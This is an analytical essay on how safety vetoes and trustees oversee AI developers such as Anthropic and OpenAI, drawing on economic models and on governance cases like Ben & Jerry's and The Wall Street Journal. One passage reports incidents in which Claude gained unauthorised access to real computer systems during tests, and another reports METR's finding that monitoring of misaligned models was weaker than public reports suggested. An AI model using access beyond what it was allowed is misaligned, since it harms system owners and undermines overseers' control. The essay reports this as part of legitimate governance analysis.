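Bodies that start out with different views can converge through appointments. Suppose the board's ideal policy is again at 4 and the trust's at 6. In each round of appointments, the company has some influence over the choice of trustees, and the trust elects some directors. Suppose each round moves the trust towards the board by a fraction *a* of the gap between them, and the board towards the trust by a fraction *b*. Each round then multiplies the gap by 1 − *a* − *b*.

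The table uses *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, so the gap halves each time. The existing policy is at 7, and the board makes the proposals.

| Rounds of appointments | Board's ideal | Trust's ideal | Board gets, with trust veto | Board gets, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| One | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Two | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Eventually | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

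After one round the trust is still one point stricter than the board, but its veto no longer affects this amendment. It could still affect other amendments. For example, if the existing policy were at 6, the trust would accept nothing below 5.2, and the board would have to settle for 5.2 instead of 4.6.

The trust hasn't necessarily lost, however, because in the long run the board itself wants 5.2, which is stricter than the 5 that the trust could enforce with its veto at the start. Both bodies end up a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the way from the board's starting point to the trust's. If the company has more influence over the trustees than they have over the board, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, both end up at 4.4. Congruence between a board and a trust could therefore mean that either has captured the other, and the two cases have opposite effects on the policy.

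It's hard to say which is happening at Anthropic. The trust elects most of the board, which suggests a high *b*. But before Stubbs joined, Kingston observed that the trustees' expertise had moved from alignment and the loss of control over AI towards foreign policy and economics. He noted as a partial exception that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of human extinction from AI. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. These observations suggest that the trustees may have to rely on the company's view of technical questions, which would make shared mistakes more likely, though they don't show that the trustees want a looser policy.

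### Bodies chosen to disagree

A developer could keep the bodies from agreeing too closely by choosing trustees who oppose the board, but this would cause gridlock. With the board's ideal at 4 and the trust's at 8, the core would cover every policy in between, and the bodies might be unable to respond even to new dangers. If the existing policy is at 6 and a new discovery makes both bodies want a policy 1 point stricter, the board's ideal moves only to 5, so it would still reject any policy stricter than 6.

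In general, if a policy starts halfway between two bodies' ideals, a shock that moves both ideals in the same direction changes the policy only if it is larger than half the gap between them. The shock must exceed 2 points when the gap is 4, but only half a point when the gap is 1. Bodies that mostly agree can therefore tighten a policy after fairly modest evidence, while opposed bodies may need something close to a disaster.

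Fried made a milder version of this point to Gioino about Anthropic's existing structure. Management and investors need the support of the trust or its directors, which in a fast-moving business "can throw sand in the gears". Opposed bodies may also not last, as Ganghof and Eppner's findings suggest, and a company can usually rewrite its rules more easily than a country can.

A second body can be useful even if it wants the same policy as the board, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes. A developer should probably look for trustees who broadly share the company's stated mission but don't depend on its executives for their jobs, money or opinions.

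### Remedies

Staggered terms are the mildest remedy. If one of five trustees' seats comes up each year, replacing a majority takes three years of appointments. One-year terms protect dissenters less, because colleagues can drop them within months. In the model above, staggering lowers *a* and *b* together, so the bodies converge more slowly but reach the same end point.

Anthropic plans to stagger its board by dividing directors into three groups with three-year terms. KSL reports that this will begin only after most founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Longer terms would not protect directors from the trust if it could still remove them at any time.

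Separate appointers can change where the bodies end up. If outside institutions chose the trustees without any influence from the company, *a* would fall to zero and the trust would stay at 6. But as long as the trust elected most of the board, the board would gradually move to 6 too. The policy would be stricter, but the trust's veto would still become redundant. To get a lasting second veto, Anthropic would have to give one to a body outside the loop, which neither elects the board nor is appointed by the trust. Using separate appointers is the most powerful remedy and the riskiest, since an outside appointer might choose badly or have interests of its own.

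A ban on equity is easy to impose, and Anthropic's trustees are already subject to one. Cuéllar's move suggests adding a waiting period, so that a former trustee could not work for the company for, say, two years. This might put off some good candidates, especially people in mid-career, but it would remove the prospect of a job as a reason to please the company, which an equity ban does not do.

Publishing the votes would let outsiders apply the last test, though it would not by itself make anyone more independent. The record should include proposals that the board withdrew after the trustees objected, since otherwise a trust whose objections always succeeded would appear never to have disagreed. Delaying publication by perhaps six months might ease trustees' fear of blame without hiding a pattern of automatic approval.

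Banning overlap would change more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI could require that most SSC members, not only the chair, have no seat on the commercial board. Those members would miss the meetings where management explains its plans. Christiano's observer role is a sensible compromise, since he can hear the commercial board's discussions without voting on a decision he may later have to judge.

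## Why a veto depends on what its holder is told

Trustees who don't depend on a company's executives for their jobs or money may still depend on them for most of what they know about its models. If the board proposes a new threshold for biological risk, the trustees probably won't have run any biological tests themselves and may not know which tests the company has run.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

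*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate possible projects, and either may learn nothing. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, and if she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever he recommends, because she can't identify a better option and expects his favourite to suit her reasonably well.

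Suppose the superior has a 20% chance of becoming informed and the subordinate a 90% chance. The superior makes her own choice 20% of the time and approves the subordinate's choice 72% of the time. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither is informed and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has most of the real authority, even though the superior has all the formal authority.

The superior also has less reason to investigate if her interests are close to the subordinate's. If α is the share of her maximum benefit that she expects from his favourite project, and *e* is the probability that he is informed, then becoming informed raises her expected benefit by 1 − α*e* of that maximum. When *e* is 0.9, she gains 55% of the maximum if α is 0.5, but only 19% if α is 0.9. Trustees who share the company's mission should cause less gridlock, but they may also check less of what the company tells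 them.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. They note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once a document arrives usually have to approve it. Spreading the benefits of intervention among several superiors has a similar effect, since each gains less from it. If three bodies must consent to a change, each might leave the checking to the other two.

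### A trustee's choice with and without evidence

The superior in this model approves readily because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. A change to a safety policy could well leave a trustee worse off than refusing it. Suppose she values a good change at 1, a harmful change at −2 and a refusal at 0. She can't tell good proposals from harmful ones without her own test, which flags 80% of harmful changes and mistakenly flags 10% of good ones.

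| What the trustee does | Value if 30% of proposals are harmful | Value if 40% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Approves unless her test flags the change | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Without the test, she should approve everything in the first case, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, and refuse everything in the second. She switches when a third of proposals are harmful, so a small loss of trust in the board could move her from approving everything to refusing everything. In both cases she gives every proposal the same answer, so her veto doesn't separate good changes from harmful ones.

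A trustee with no test of her own could demand to see the company's test results. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed superior can sometimes withhold approval until her subordinate shows her evidence that rules out a bad project, provided she can verify it. If the company runs the test above on every proposal but shows only clean results, the trustee can refuse whenever she sees no result and do as well as if she had run the test herself.

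This works less well if she doesn't know which tests exist. Suppose 30% of proposals are harmful and the company secretly tests only one in ten. About 32% of the proposals that reach her without a clean result are harmful. That is just below a third, so she approves them all, including any that failed a test. So she needs a list of the tests the company has run as well as their results.

### Why executives hold back

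Much of what executives tell trustees is hard to verify, such as an assurance that the company's monitoring is good enough. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents the standard model of such messages. In it, an informed sender can say anything without penalty, and a receiver then decides what to do. The further apart their interests are, the less detail the messages can convey.

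For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The trust wants the strictness of the safeguards to equal the danger, while management wants it one point lower. If the trust believed exact figures, management would report 5 when the danger was 6. The trust would learn to discount these reports, and in the most informative equilibrium management can only convey whether the danger is above or below 7. The trust sets strictness at 8.5 if told the danger is above 7 and at 3.5 if told it is below. Management has no reason to lie, because it prefers 8.5 when the danger is above 7 and 3.5 when it is below. At exactly 7 it wants 6, which is equally far from both.

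If the gap between them were 0.2 points, management could convey five grades of danger. At 2.5 points or more, its messages would carry no information. In general, the number of grades is the largest whole number *N* for which *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 5 divided by the gap.

A vote on an amendment may be harder still, because the trust can only accept or refuse. Once management has decided to propose a change, it wants the trust to accept and will call the change safe whether or not it is, so the trust learns little more than that management likes the proposal.

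Giving a body a veto can also reduce what others tell it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, someone who has the final say always gains from keeping an adviser informed, because he can use good advice and ignore the rest. But someone who can be overruled shares information with the decision-maker only if the share of his maximum benefit that he expects from her informed choice is larger than his own chance of being informed. If the expected share is 50% and his chance of being informed is 80%, he does better by withholding information and hoping she approves his proposal. Anthropic's executives might therefore brief the trustees less openly if they needed the trustees' consent to amendments instead of only having to consult them.

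*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) describes a similar problem in companies. A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, but also gives the board more to question. An independent board monitors more closely, so the executive may tell it less, and shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board. Giving advice and oversight to separate bodies can ease this trade-off. A developer might try this by leaving advice to the board and oversight to the trust, although at Anthropic the trust elects most of the directors who would hear what executives told the board.

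In these models, silence is a free choice. A consent rule can make an approval valid only after a full briefing, which is probably the best answer to both objections.

### What OpenAI's board said it was not told

OpenAI's board had full formal authority over Sam Altman when it dismissed him in November 2023. Its statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples.

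Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes the failure to tell the board about the release look less serious. The claim about safety processes matters more for a consent rule, because directors can't judge whether a safeguard works if they have a false account of it.

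OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that reviewed major releases. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied the claim, then confirmed that it had run small tests of an early version in Bing before the board reviewed them. The board approved the tests afterwards.

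Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway. They had just left a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. She also writes that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Asking for documents worked in this case, but the directors could not have asked about the India test before they knew of it.

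The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reached a different conclusion about its cause. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had given him no chance to respond.

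The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the directors could have lost trust in Altman over what he had not told them even if no single omission concerned a dangerous product. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed each incident. But if the India test happened as Hagey and Microsoft describe, the body that was supposed to approve it first had no effect on the decision, and the directors who might have objected found out by chance.

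### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's outside reviewers have recently had much better information than the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came in a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one part of it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

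Examples in the private material that were missing from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. A trustee who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

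METR then got much closer access for a second assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace and company equipment and Anthropic could still require some redactions.

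Anthropic used that right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe, at least in outline, what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

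The two versions of the August report also differed on an important estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

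The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3, well short of the doubling in the company's threshold for automated AI research. After seeing the private report and other internal data, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Outside review can also reveal things that the company doesn't know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, the company noticed a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.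 Before the company assembled the transcripts for METR, even executives with a duty to brief trustees honestly could not have told them about the fourth incident, because the executives would not have known about it.

### What Anthropic's trustees are entitled to know

Anthropic's trustees have several rights to information, mostly about models and major transactions. They have powers over external review and, since April 2026, have also been entitled to regular briefings, although Anthropic's summary of that change doesn't specify what a briefing must contain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the reviewer Anthropic wants as, among other things, "candid and disinterested".

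The company's charter adds a right to advance notice. According to Loops, the version in force before the stock-market listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Loops presumes that the notice lets the trustees act through the directors they elect. Advance notice is much more useful than a report after the event. In 2008, the committee meant to protect editorial independence at Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, did not learn that the Journal's top editor was leaving until after the decision had been made.

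These rights don't fit amendments to the safety policy well. The trustees can order a review of a Risk Report, which would help them judge a change to a threshold if the report covered the same evidence. It would not show which alternatives the Board had considered or how an amendment would have affected past releases. A review might also come too late, because METR's reviews of the February and August reports came out roughly two to three months after the reports, and the Board doesn't have to wait for one before it amends the policy. A veto would help even if the trustees knew nothing more, because they could refuse to vote until a review was ready.

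### Ways to inform a veto holder

A consent rule could give trustees better information in four main ways, each of which costs some secrecy and time.

| Remedy | Cost in secrecy | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff and budget | A few more people know sensitive details | Months to recruit, then little for each decision |
| Direct access to employees | Employees may reveal more than the trustees need | Hours or days |
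| Commissioned evaluations | An outside organisation sees internal data | Two or three months, or less if evaluators are already on site |
| Penalties for incomplete briefing | Executives hand over extra material to protect themselves | Longer briefings and later disputes |

The most direct way to reduce the trustees' overload is to give them staff. Two or three technical experts who worked only for the trust could follow the company's tests all year, so the trustees would have some knowledge to draw on when an amendment arrived. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems. If the trust's staff could search those logs too, they would not have to rely on managers to choose what they saw. But the logs would contain many of the company's most valuable secrets, so the staff would have to work under strict security. The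 waiting period that trustees face before joining the company should also apply to the staff.

Trustees can get information from employees quickly and with little effort. OpenAI's directors learned of the India test this way, but only by luck. Regular private meetings between trustees and the people who run safety tests would be more reliable. Anthropic already has channels for employees to report possible breaches of its policy, and in March 2026 it published an update that added a way to make informal inquiries. A proposed amendment isn't a breach, though, so employees would need an explicit right to talk to trustees about it. Some would still keep quiet to protect their careers, and others might exaggerate to win an internal argument.

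Commissioned evaluations produce the best evidence and take the longest. In the first case of the trustee's example, the test raises the value of her decisions from 0.10 to 0.51. If waiting for it reduced the benefit of every good change by the same proportion, waiting would still be worthwhile unless the loss exceeded about 65%. Waiting would make less sense if the change tightened the policy against a danger that had already appeared. The trustees should receive the unredacted results, since the reason for hiding them from competitors doesn't apply to people bound by confidentiality.

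Evaluators can also accept the company's facts but disagree with its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Trustees with a veto could have made their approval conditional on that revision.

A penalty deters management from hiding information only if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. Suppose an approval is worth 10 to management, and the trustees would refuse it if they saw a bad test result. If the trustees have a 50% chance of discovering the omission and cancelling the approval immediately, hiding the result is still worth 5 on average. The penalty on discovery would have to exceed 10 to make disclosure the better choice. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 40. A fine or the loss of a bonus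 might be enough in the first case, but the second would probably require dismissal.

Raising the chance of discovery would therefore be better than relying on very severe penalties, and staff and employee contacts both make discovery more likely. The penalty should apply only to people who knowingly withhold information. If executives could lose their jobs over an incident like the one Anthropic's first search missed, they would have a reason to search less carefully, or to bury the trustees in documents to avoid being accused of leaving anything out.

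## How independent consent bodies have fared in other companies

A company may find a way round its trustees' veto even when the trustees are well informed. No AI developer's trust is publicly known to have refused something its board wanted, so evidence on how owners treat a veto has to come from other organizations. Three of the bodies below were set up when a company was sold, because people on the selling side, or the government, wanted to protect something the buyer might later find inconvenient. The fourth belongs to the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

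### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to a largely independent board. Co-founder Ben Cohen filed the merger agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). The agreement let a majority of the board stop Ben & Jerry's chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that the step would harm the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and could replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

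Seven of the eleven directors were independent. They nominated their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

The board seems to have used its powers with some success for about twenty years. The plaintiffs' 2026 court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. The brief gives only one side of the dispute, but Unilever had little reason to fight hard over such questions.

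Unilever did fight the board's resolution to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. According to Legal Newsline, it opposed the resolution for a year before Ben & Jerry's acted on it in July 2021. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business, including the trademark rights, without the board's consent. The board could veto actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, but the parent company made this sale itself. The independent directors sued in July and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make charitable payments, but the sale stood.

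The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and, as Fortune (2024) reported, donations to two advocacy groups. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post mentioning Donald Trump and forced out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the directors. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

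In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve as a Ben & Jerry's director, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the limit disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever. The merger agreement restricted the removal of directors, but Magnum treated these directors as ineligible. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules.

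On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, but conceded that the limits on their power to sue were "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

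The merger agreement listed who could enforce which promises. Individual directors could sue over appointments and removals. Two named people could sue to protect the company's living-wage policy, and Unilever had to reimburse their reasonable legal fees. But the list gave no outsider or director a right to enforce the board's authority over the social mission or the brand. Ben & Jerry's was also a party to the agreement, but people chosen by its owner would decide whether the company sued that owner.

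The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026), Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments followed the merger agreement.

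Magnum has since accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and she is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. If true, the accusation could justify replacing her as chair, but not disqualifying two other directors for long service.

### The Wall Street Journal

When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007, the family that had controlled Dow Jones insisted on a special committee to protect the Journal's editorial independence. News Corporation agreed that the committee would have to approve the appointment and removal of the Journal's managing editor and editorial page editor. The committee also had to approve any change to their jobs serious enough to force them out, such as a large pay cut. News Corporation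 still set the editors' budgets.

The committee's five members had staggered five-year terms and chose their own successors. News Corporation could object to a new member only on reasonable grounds and within ten working days. Members could remove a colleague for neglecting the job only by unanimous vote, and disagreement over a decision did not count as neglect. The committee could publish its findings in the Journal. It could also seek legal enforcement of its decisions (Article & Journal Resources, *Meet the Editorial Committee*, 2007).

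The committee was tested within months. Murdoch phoned the members separately on 21 April 2008 to tell them that the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, was resigning, according to *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned*. Time magazine published the news that evening, and Dow Jones confirmed it the next day. The committee's agreement did not cover resignations, as Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial committee meets to discuss ME resignation* (2008) pointed out. Brauchli said he had not thought he needed to report a voluntary resignation. A critic had argued days earlier, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008), that the clause about forcing an editor out applied.

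The committee complained that the process "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, Newswatch reported in *WSJ editor's resignation process flawed* (2008). But it saw no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli, according to Poynter (2011). It then approved his successor, Robert Thomson, despite its concerns about Thomson's part in the departure. The committee said it was satisfied that editorial integrity was not at issue, and the Journal's publisher apologised, WARC reported.

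The affair led News Corporation to agree to a better rule, which requires timely notice and the committee's approval before anyone takes steps that might lead to an editor's removal, according to Talking Biz News. The committee still exists, and Dow Jones confirmed in a March 2026 announcement that the Journal needs its approval to appoint an editor-in-chief or an editorial page editor.

### The Times and The Sunday Times

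Murdoch had accepted a similar arrangement in Britain in 1981, when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times. The government allowed the purchase without a competition inquiry, subject to several conditions. One was that he needed the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors to appoint or dismiss either editor. These directors also had to approve new members of their group. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence, a much stronger sanction than either American body had.

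Harold Evans became editor of The Times that year. In March 1982, Murdoch asked him to resign. Evans held out for about a week and then resigned, so the independent directors never voted on dismissing him. He could have refused and made them decide, but even if he had won, he would have had to run the paper against its owner's wishes. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times*, he accused Murdoch of breaking the promises of editorial independence.

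Decades later, Murdoch's company asked the government to release it from the undertakings, arguing that the news market had changed greatly since 1981. The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, agreed in 2022. The independent directors had a veto over editors, but a minister could end that veto without their consent.

People negotiating the Dow Jones sale knew about this history. International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reported during the talks that the proposed committee resembled the one at The Times, which Evans and press watchdogs said had failed to stop Murdoch from influencing editorial affairs. The drafters of the Dow Jones agreement may have learned from The Times, because they covered indirect ways of forcing an editor out, but they left out resignation, which was how Evans had left.

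### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and internet addresses. When the United States government gave up its oversight role in 2016, ICANN created the Empowered Community, a legal entity through which five groups can check its board's power. The groups represent regional address registries, managers of country domains such as .uk, organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Each group chooses its own representatives.

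ICANN's board can change ordinary bylaws unless the community rejects the change, but a change to a "fundamental" bylaw takes effect only with the community's approval. Three quarters of the directors must first vote for the change. At least three of the community's five groups must then support it, and two objections are enough to block it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each group independently favours 80% of needed changes and 40% of harmful ones. If groups object to every change they don't favour, a change needs support from four of the five, and the community passes about 74% of the needed changes that reach it and 9% of the harmful ones. If doubtful groups stay silent instead, a change needs only three supporters, and these shares rise to 94% and 32%. A group that stays silent because it lacks time or expertise could therefore make the rule much weaker.

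The community first used this power in 2017, when it approved a change that let a new board committee handle requests to reconsider ICANN's decisions. That change was administrative and uncontroversial, and later uses also appear to have been mostly routine. ICANN has no owner who could profit from bypassing the community, and its board has not obviously tried to. The procedure works, but it hasn't been tested by a dispute like the one over Ben & Jerry's.

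### What made the difference

| Body | What triggers its power | Who appoints it | Money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | Chief executive's decisions on products, marketing and trademark | Independent directors name successors, whom the owner must elect | Owner funds the related charity | Directors can sue over board seats but not over the mission |
| Dow Jones committee | Appointing or removing top editors | Members, with the owner's reasonable approval | Company pays members | Committee can seek legal enforcement |
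| Times directors, until 2022 | Appointing or dismissing an editor | Existing independent directors approve new ones | Company pays directors | Criminal law |
| ICANN's community | Changing a fundamental bylaw | Each group chooses its own representatives | ICANN pays the community's costs in formal disputes | Independent review, then courts |

The owners in the first three cases mostly got what they wanted through an action that the rule did not clearly cover. Two editors resigned and so were not dismissed, and Magnum's directors became ineligible and so, by its account, were not removed. The trigger for consent should therefore depend on a decision's effect as well as its form, as it does in the amended Dow Jones agreement. For a safety policy, the rule could apply to any decision that lets the developer do something the existing text forbids, whether the developer calls it an amendment,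 a clarification or a one-off exception.

ICANN's trigger is harder to avoid because it protects a text. If the community does not approve a new bylaw, the old one stays in force, whereas the Dow Jones committee could not bring back an editor who had left. An amendment to a safety policy is like a bylaw, but releasing a model under that amendment is more like an editor's resignation, because a court that later found the amendment invalid could not undo what people had already done with the model. The consent rule should therefore require approval before the developer acts on a change, not just before it publishes the final wording.

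Criminal penalties backed the rule at The Times, but they were irrelevant once Evans resigned, because a resignation did not trigger the rule. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had an arguable case that Unilever had broken its promises on the social mission, but they had no right to bring most of it to court. A developer that gives a trust a veto should therefore say explicitly that the trustees can sue in their own name to enforce it. The law of trusts raises further questions about who may enforce such a veto.

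Ben & Jerry's owners could also apply pressure through funding. The merger agreement guaranteed charitable contributions for ten years, after which the owner could stop them if it no longer found the foundation's work reasonably acceptable. In July 2026, the foundation said its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing it (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Members of the Dow Jones committee each received $100,000 a year, according to Fox Business' *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal*. There is no evidence that the fee influenced them, but it gave them a reason not to resign in protest. ICANN's promise to pay the community's legal costs in a formal dispute is the most useful of the four arrangements, because a body with the right to sue a large company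 may not be able to afford to.

How the bodies chose their members explains less, since all four had considerable control over their own membership yet fared very differently. Ben & Jerry's board resisted its owner the most and lost nearly all its members, while the Dow Jones committee complained, approved the new editor and survived. This fits Ganghof and Eppner's finding that countries tend to weaken or abolish vetoes that regularly get in the way. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the Ben & Jerry's dispute concerned Gaza and Trump, and Magnum might have reacted less strongly to a dispute over ingredients.

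These cases provide a list of methods that have overcome real vetoes, and anyone drafting a consent rule can check the rule against that list. They can't show how often independent consent bodies fail. The cases are well known largely because something went wrong, and an owner who quietly drops a plan that a board would refuse gets no press coverage. Two of the cases also involve the same owner.

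Ben & Jerry's board sat inside a subsidiary, so the parent company could act without its consent, as it did when it sold the Israeli business. That would be much harder at Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the directors of the top-level company. But a developer that creates its own trust may find its promise easier to reinterpret than a buyer who made one to a seller, because the developer has mostly made the promise to itself.

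## Which outside party could hold a veto

Developers have a harder time reinterpreting promises made to people outside the company, such as those OpenAI has made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These agreements are probably the closest existing model for an outside veto over an AI developer, although they give the attorneys general less say than one might expect.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

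State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This supervisory role gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure its commercial business. In October 2025, each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, and the two lists overlap heavily. The table shows the main terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

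| Step | Whose consent it needs | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the commercial company's mission | Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Reducing the rights of the Foundation's special shares | Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Change of control | Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Foundation | Nothing specific |
| Commercial company's actions on safety and security | SSC | A copy of the contract that creates this right |
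| Changing the SSC's authority | Nobody outside OpenAI | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| Ending the memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general | Consent |

The attorney general therefore has a veto only over ending the agreement. Still, 21 days is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. A notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can treat an incomplete one as never filed. He can also hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. These are good ways to keep a veto holder informed, but they don't apply to changes in the safety policy.

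The memorandum also helps clarify whether the SSC can reject a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the framework itself leaves open. The memorandum promises the committee a contract that includes "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. Rewriting the framework is plausibly such an action, in which case OpenAI already has a consent rule. However, the right has to be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it covers.

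The SSC can also halt a release that the policy's thresholds would permit. Loosening the policy would leave this power in place but remove the most obvious reason to use it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. Outsiders can't tell how much the company minded without knowing which models or risks were involved, but his testimony is better evidence than most safety committees can offer.

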